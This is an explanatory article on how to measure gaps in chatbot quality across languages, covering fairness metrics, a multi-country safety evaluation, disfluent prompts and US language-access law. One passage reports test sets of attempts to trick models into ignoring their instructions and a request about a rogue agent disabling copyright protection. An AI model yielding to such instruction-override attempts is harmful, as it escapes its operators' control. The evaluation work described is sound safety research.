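People who agree that a gap is unfair can still disagree about which model is fairest, because the answer depends on how they measure the gap. The scores below, in per cent, are invented for three models in three languages, with the best result on each measure in bold.

| Model | English | Spanish | Vietnamese | Largest difference from English | Lowest ratio to English | Score in worst-served language |
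|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 44 | 40 | **10 points** | 80% | 40 |
| B | 90 | 84 | 76 | 14 points | **84%** | 76 |
| C | 98 | 88 | 78 | 20 points | 80% | **78** |

Model C has the highest score in all three languages, so speakers of each would be better off with it. A rule based only on gaps would reject it, because model A has the smallest difference from English and model B has the best ratio (76 / 90). Model A's difference is small only because the model is poor in every language. Ratios also depend on whether one counts right or wrong answers. Model C makes 11 times as many errors in Vietnamese as in English (22% against 2%), while model A makes only 1.2 times as many.

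Choudhury and Deshpande recommend choosing the model with the highest score in its worst-served language. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. They reject strict equality because it can lead to a less accurate model overall. They also reject the plain average, which lets gains in strong languages make up for losses in weak ones.

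Judging a model by its worst-served language works poorly when the tests aren't equally hard. A developer who applied this rule to INCLUDE 2.0 would work on Galician, where bad questions probably lowered the scores, before languages that need help more. The rule also gives a language with 350,000 speakers the same weight as one with 350 million.

In the ISD results, GPT-5.5 ranks first on all three measures, but second place depends on the measure. Grok is second by the difference between English and Spanish scores and by their ratio. Gemini is second by Spanish score, although it lost at least twice as many points as Grok between English and Spanish. The Spanish score is more useful to a Spanish-speaking voter, who has more reason to care about the answer she gets than about how much better it would have been in English. A developer can learn more from the difference, because it shows how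 much the model would improve in Spanish if it matched its own performance in English.

### The grader is part of the yardstick

All three yardsticks depend on graders applying the same standard in different languages. Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, France, Kenya, the UK and other countries jointly tested whether models handle harmful requests safely in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both now old models. People judged whether each answer was acceptable.

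Acceptability in French and English differed by only about 1% on average, but some types of prompt showed larger gaps, in both directions. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on requests for private information, and 8 to 10 points better in English on attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. The French lead is weak evidence because that set had only 36 requests, so 6 to 8 points amounts to two or three answers. The English lead comes from a set of 251 attempts.

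Part of the difference came from the graders. One request was about how a rogue agent could disable copyright protection. The answers in the two languages had similar content, but the English grader thought the details too thin to act on, and the French grader didn't. If two graders judge 100 pairs of identical answers, and one accepts 90 while the other accepts 87, the result is a three-point language gap. Across all the languages, more than 80% of the mismatches with English came from differences in content. This makes large gaps more credible, but a 1% gap is still impossible to interpret.

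Language models also grade inconsistently across languages. The institutes' LLM judge disagreed with people on 8.3% of the labels in French and 18.9% in Japanese.

The same problem affects the ISD results, though probably less. Whether an answer is incomplete is a matter of judgement, so the ten points of the gap that come from missing details depend on how strict the analysts were in each language. The six points from outdated or false answers are more reliable, because anyone can check a deadline against the law. De la Fuente and colleagues guarded against uneven grading by rereading 300 answers side by side, from the questions where the codes for the two languages differed most. They don't publish how often the analysts agreed.

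### Could Spanish speakers just ask in English?

About a third of eligible voters in California are Latino, and one in five of those speak only Spanish, according to a UCLA institute cited in The Star's *Voting rights groups worry AI models are generating inaccurate and misleading responses* (2024). Many others write English but not fluently, and they may get worse answers from language models as a result.

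In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took prompts that Chinese speakers had written to chatbots and had a model translate each one into English several times, at different levels of skill in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling). This produced 190,911 variants. The researchers gave 5,000 of them to 34 open-weight models, and an LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5.

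Less fluent prompts got worse answers. Each one-step improvement in a writing skill, on a four-point scale, was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better, depending on the skill. Going from the lowest to the highest score on the skill with the largest effect would therefore add about 0.4 points, roughly what the researchers would expect from a model almost a hundred times as large. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but their answers tended to match the prompt's vocabulary and organisation. Someone who uses a chatbot to make up for weak English may therefore get a weaker letter than a fluent writer would.

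The result applies only loosely to voters. All the tasks involved writing, such as drafting or editing a text, whereas a voter's question like "Can I vote by mail in Texas?" takes little English to ask. A model wrote the disfluent prompts, so they may not resemble what English learners write. The content score measures how well a prompt develops its ideas, and a vague request gets a worse answer in any language. In a further comparison of prompts with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. The judge's scores agreed only moderately with those of two people (a correlation of 0.55).

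Switching to English would probably help a bilingual voter with a short factual question, since the average gain in the ISD test was 16 points. But she would have to know that the Spanish answer was worse and be able to follow legal instructions in English. Switching chatbots would often help more. GPT-5.5 gave complete answers to 82% of the questions in Spanish, while Grok, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek and Muse Spark did so for 61% to 66% in English.

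### What the law requires

Section 203 of the US Voting Rights Act requires certain states and counties to provide ballots, forms and assistance in a minority language as well as in English. It applies where enough voting-age citizens share a language and have limited English, for example more than 10,000 in one county, and where their illiteracy rate is above the national rate. The Census Bureau's 2021 list covers all of Texas for Spanish. Justice Department guidelines call for translated material to be clear, complete and accurate, which is close to ISD's top code. These duties apply to governments, not to the companies that run chatbots. But if a covered county put a chatbot on its own website, its Spanish answers would probably have to meet the same standard.

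In health care, a 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers machine translation. Providers and insurers that receive federal money must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or benefits, when accuracy is essential, or when the language is complex or technical. The rule sets no minimum score for translation quality. It is also unclear how it applies to a chatbot that writes its answer directly in Spanish, because the translator has no original text to compare it with.

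Neither law sets a minimum quality for a commercial chatbot in each language, and no other US law seems to. De la Fuente and colleagues note that state laws and bills on advanced AI concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and mass casualties, and that companies can choose whether to report how reliable their election answers are. The researchers want lawmakers to require risk assessments that cover harm to democratic participation. They also want developers to hold answers in other languages to the same standard of completeness as English ones.

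The effect of a legal minimum would depend on what it measured. If the law limited the difference from English, a company could comply by making its English answers worse. A minimum score for each language would avoid this, but companies might respond by dropping support for languages that fall short. Regulators would also need equally hard questions in every language and graders who apply the same standard.
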